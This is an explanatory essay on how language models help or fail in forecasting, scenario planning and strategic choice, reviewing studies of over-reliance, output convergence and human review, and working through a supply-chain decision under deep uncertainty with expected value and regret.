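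These results are too uncertain to support advice on how to use a model. Ming didn't assign the styles, so people who reason well may be more likely to argue with a model. Nine people who worked in teams of three also provide less independent evidence than nine strangers would. The people who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104, worse than the 0.071 that the weakest model scored by itself, so they either changed its answers or drew harder questions. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one.

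Another 30 people used a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who might otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149, no better than people without a model. Users rated their satisfaction with it at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

Showing people the evidence may be a better remedy for over-reliance on AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help on a rating task. Most didn't make people more accurate, but showing them the AI's search results and selected evidence did, because they could better judge when to rely on the AI. For an unprecedented event, though, there may be little evidence to show.

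*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 people whose forecasting bots had won prizes in recent tournaments. One of the most successful said that he could beat the market by a wide margin when the research was very good. His bot once counted 29 dots in an image of a web page to answer a question that asked for a number of cities. Many builders added complexity that didn't help, and tested their changes piecemeal because they found it hard to tell how well a bot was doing. A planner working on a ten-year question will find this far harder, because the tournament questions resolved within a season.

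Users can also trust a model selectively. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten was pleased when a second AI system and a human superforecaster roughly agreed with the first system's estimate of a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040. The two systems then gave chances of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, which the blogger's movement is working towards. The blogger dismissed those figures because the question fell outside the range on which such systems are probably good. That may be right, but the systems' short track record is no better evidence for their forecast about colds.

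### Listing what could happen

Scenario planners write a few stories about how the present might develop and prepare for each, without predicting which will come true. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) traces the method's prominence to the oil company Shell, whose planners had worked through an oil supply disruption before the 1973 embargo. A good scenario is plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it challenges what the organisation expects. The scenarios must also differ in structure. A workshop usually produces three to five, often by combining the possible values of the two most uncertain factors.

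Software can produce far more scenarios. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) evaluated 8,356 automatically generated scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents do office work. Workers rated 450 of them, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. Gemini 3 Flash rated the full set and gave averages of 4.81 and 1.80. Such a list could remind a manager of an ordinary risk, but the ratings can't show whether it includes the event that will matter. In 2018, a rater might well have given an accurate description of 2020 a low plausibility score.

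Listing more factors doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. Csaszar and colleagues cite an experiment by Kanis and colleagues (2026) in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, scenarios drafted by language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves. In a story about oil, for example, a cartel might fall apart while its joint embargo stays in force. Their own program, Polyscene, which is not a language model, finds every distinct outcome that it can reach within a set number of events. An analyst first writes down the possible events, what each requires and changes, and rules such as "an embargo needs a united cartel".

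Polyscene's scenarios for the Suez Canal, which started from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events, included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in December 2023. They missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The two successes are weak evidence of foresight, because the researchers published their rules in 2026, when they knew what had happened. Polyscene also can't include an event that nobody has written into its rules. A language model could suggest events to add, and the program could remove the contradictions, but somebody would still have to decide which suggestions to include.

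### Whether everyone gets the same scenarios

If many planners use the same few models, they may all prepare for the same futures. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) explains why this kind of similarity is dangerous for firms. A change that ruins one way of operating may leave others viable, but firms that have become alike are likely to suffer together. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers given AI ideas produced stories that readers judged more creative but that were more similar to one another.

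*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the strongest claim of this kind, reporting that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, their answers fell into just two main groups, comparing time to a river or to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant answer and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, and 36 other comparisons appeared at least once. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

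The original study counted two answers as alike if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because they responded to the same prompt. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither study collected answers from people, so we don't know how much of that convergence is specific to models.

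For planners, how concentrated the answers are matters more than how many groups they fall into. Two users who each asked one of these models once would both have received a river about 65% of the time. But the models also gave rarer answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. A planner can therefore ask for many scenarios, or for ones that break a stated assumption, without waiting for developers to train different models.

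Work that looks alike may still contain different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared entries to Kaggle programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The code became more similar in wording, but Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches did. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) found that generic AI tended to produce similar marketing campaigns, and that adapting it to each user made the campaigns more creative. In the forecasting trial, Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that a shared assistant made the group's combined forecast less accurate. None of these studies measured whether scenarios about the future became more alike, so the risk to planners is plausible but unproven.

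### Choosing what to do

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina asked seven models to choose between opposing business strategies, such as automating work or using technology to assist workers. According to University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, they tested seven such choices and varied the wording of the prompt and the type of company, from a start-up to a conglomerate. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that across 15,000 simulations the models usually favored the same fashionable option, a pattern the researchers call "trendslop".

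Models may agree because the advice is good. If assisting workers is better for most companies, a good adviser would recommend it most of the time, and the simulations included no outcomes that could show whether it is. It's more worrying that a start-up and a conglomerate often got the same advice, because a model whose advice barely changes with the company's circumstances may not adjust it for a new situation either. The researchers still recommend using models to generate alternatives and find blind spots, both of which involve listing possibilities.

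A better estimate can also lead to a worse decision. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a bakery where AI support made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered total sales. Whether the bakery gained depends on how much it loses for each loaf it throws away and each customer it disappoints, and a demand forecast doesn't include those losses.

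### Human review and documented use

Governments and developers have set rules that keep a person responsible for some important decisions. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security, without human review.

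Such rules settle who is responsible, but a reviewer can follow them without contributing anything. In Ming's study, the people who used a model to check their own guesses kept a human in charge but scored far worse than the models alone. The directive on weapons also doesn't address a language model whose advisory text shapes a commander's view long before anyone considers using force.

The research organisation RAND discloses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The models therefore helped write advice for policymakers, but this is not evidence that a government has acted on a model's recommendation. Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use AI for research and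 to supplement their own analysis. Astral Codex Ten predicts that defence analysts will cite AI forecasts in their presentations.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as exact numbers to optimise around. They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The advice is sensible, but preparation costs money, so planners need a way to tell when an uncertain probability should change what they do.

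### When an error about a rare future matters

Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when they don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Suppose the manufacturer can keep one cheap supplier whose parts come through the canal (option A) or pay more for two suppliers on different routes (option B). A model gives probabilities for three futures. The payoffs below are in millions of dollars.

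| Future | Model's probability | A pays | B pays | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal stays open | 60% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Short delays | 38% | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Canal closes for months | 2% | −20 | 2 | 22 | 0 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

$$A:\;0.60\times 10+0.38\times 8+0.02\times(-20)=8.64$$
$$B:\;0.60\times 6+0.38\times 6+0.02\times 2=5.92$$

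By this measure A is better. A planner may instead want to limit the largest regret, where regret is the difference between what an option pays in a given future and what the best option would have paid there. A's largest regret is 22 and B's is 4, so this planner chooses B. Under the model's probabilities, choosing B over A costs $2.72 million on average.

How wrong must the 2% be before B also wins on expected value? If the canal doesn't close, and the other two futures keep their ratio of 60 to 38, A pays about 9.22 on average and B pays 6, a lead of 3.22 for A. If the canal closes, A is behind by 22. With a closure probability of p, A is better only when

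$$3.22\,(1-p)>22\,p$$

which means that p must be below about 12.8%. If the true chance is 10%, the model was wrong by a factor of five and A is still the better choice. If it is 15%, the same forecast leads to the wrong decision. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need an exact probability, only good reason to believe that it is below or above about 13%.

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If a closure would cost A $200 million instead of $20 million, B becomes better at a probability of about 1.6%. The company would then need to know whether the chance of a closure is nearer 1% or 2%, and there have been too few closures to tell. Models' errors about extreme outcomes matter most in decisions like this one.

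Limiting the largest regret requires no probabilities, but a single absurd disaster on the list can decide the result, because the method ignores how unlikely it is. An adaptable plan can be a better compromise. Suppose the manufacturer could keep one supplier, pay another to stand ready, and earn 9, 7 and −5 in the three futures. This option has the highest expected value whenever the chance of closure is between about 6% and 24%, so the company could choose it with only a rough estimate of that chance. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend flexible plans that state which signs should prompt a review.

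### A future that is not on the list

The model's three probabilities add up to 100%, so they assign no probability to any other future. Suppose there is a fourth future, in which a war stops all deliveries from the additional supplier while the company still owes it money. In that future, A would earn 5 and B would lose 50. B's largest regret is now 55, against 22 for A, so the rule that favoured B now favours A, a change the company could not have foreseen from the original table.

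Planners can reserve some probability for futures they haven't thought of. If the manufacturer sets aside 5%, A still has the higher expected value unless B outperforms it in those futures by more than about $52 million on average. That shows how large a surprise would have to be to change the decision, but the 5% is a guess, and planners can't calculate payoffs for events that nobody has described.

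Asking several models and people with different backgrounds will produce a longer list of possible futures, but the list may still omit the one that matters most. An adaptable plan may help with some of the omitted events. Planners who rely on warning signs to prompt a review can also miss events, because they have to choose in advance what to watch. A company that monitored only canal traffic would not learn of a shortage at its supplier's factory until the parts failed to arrive.
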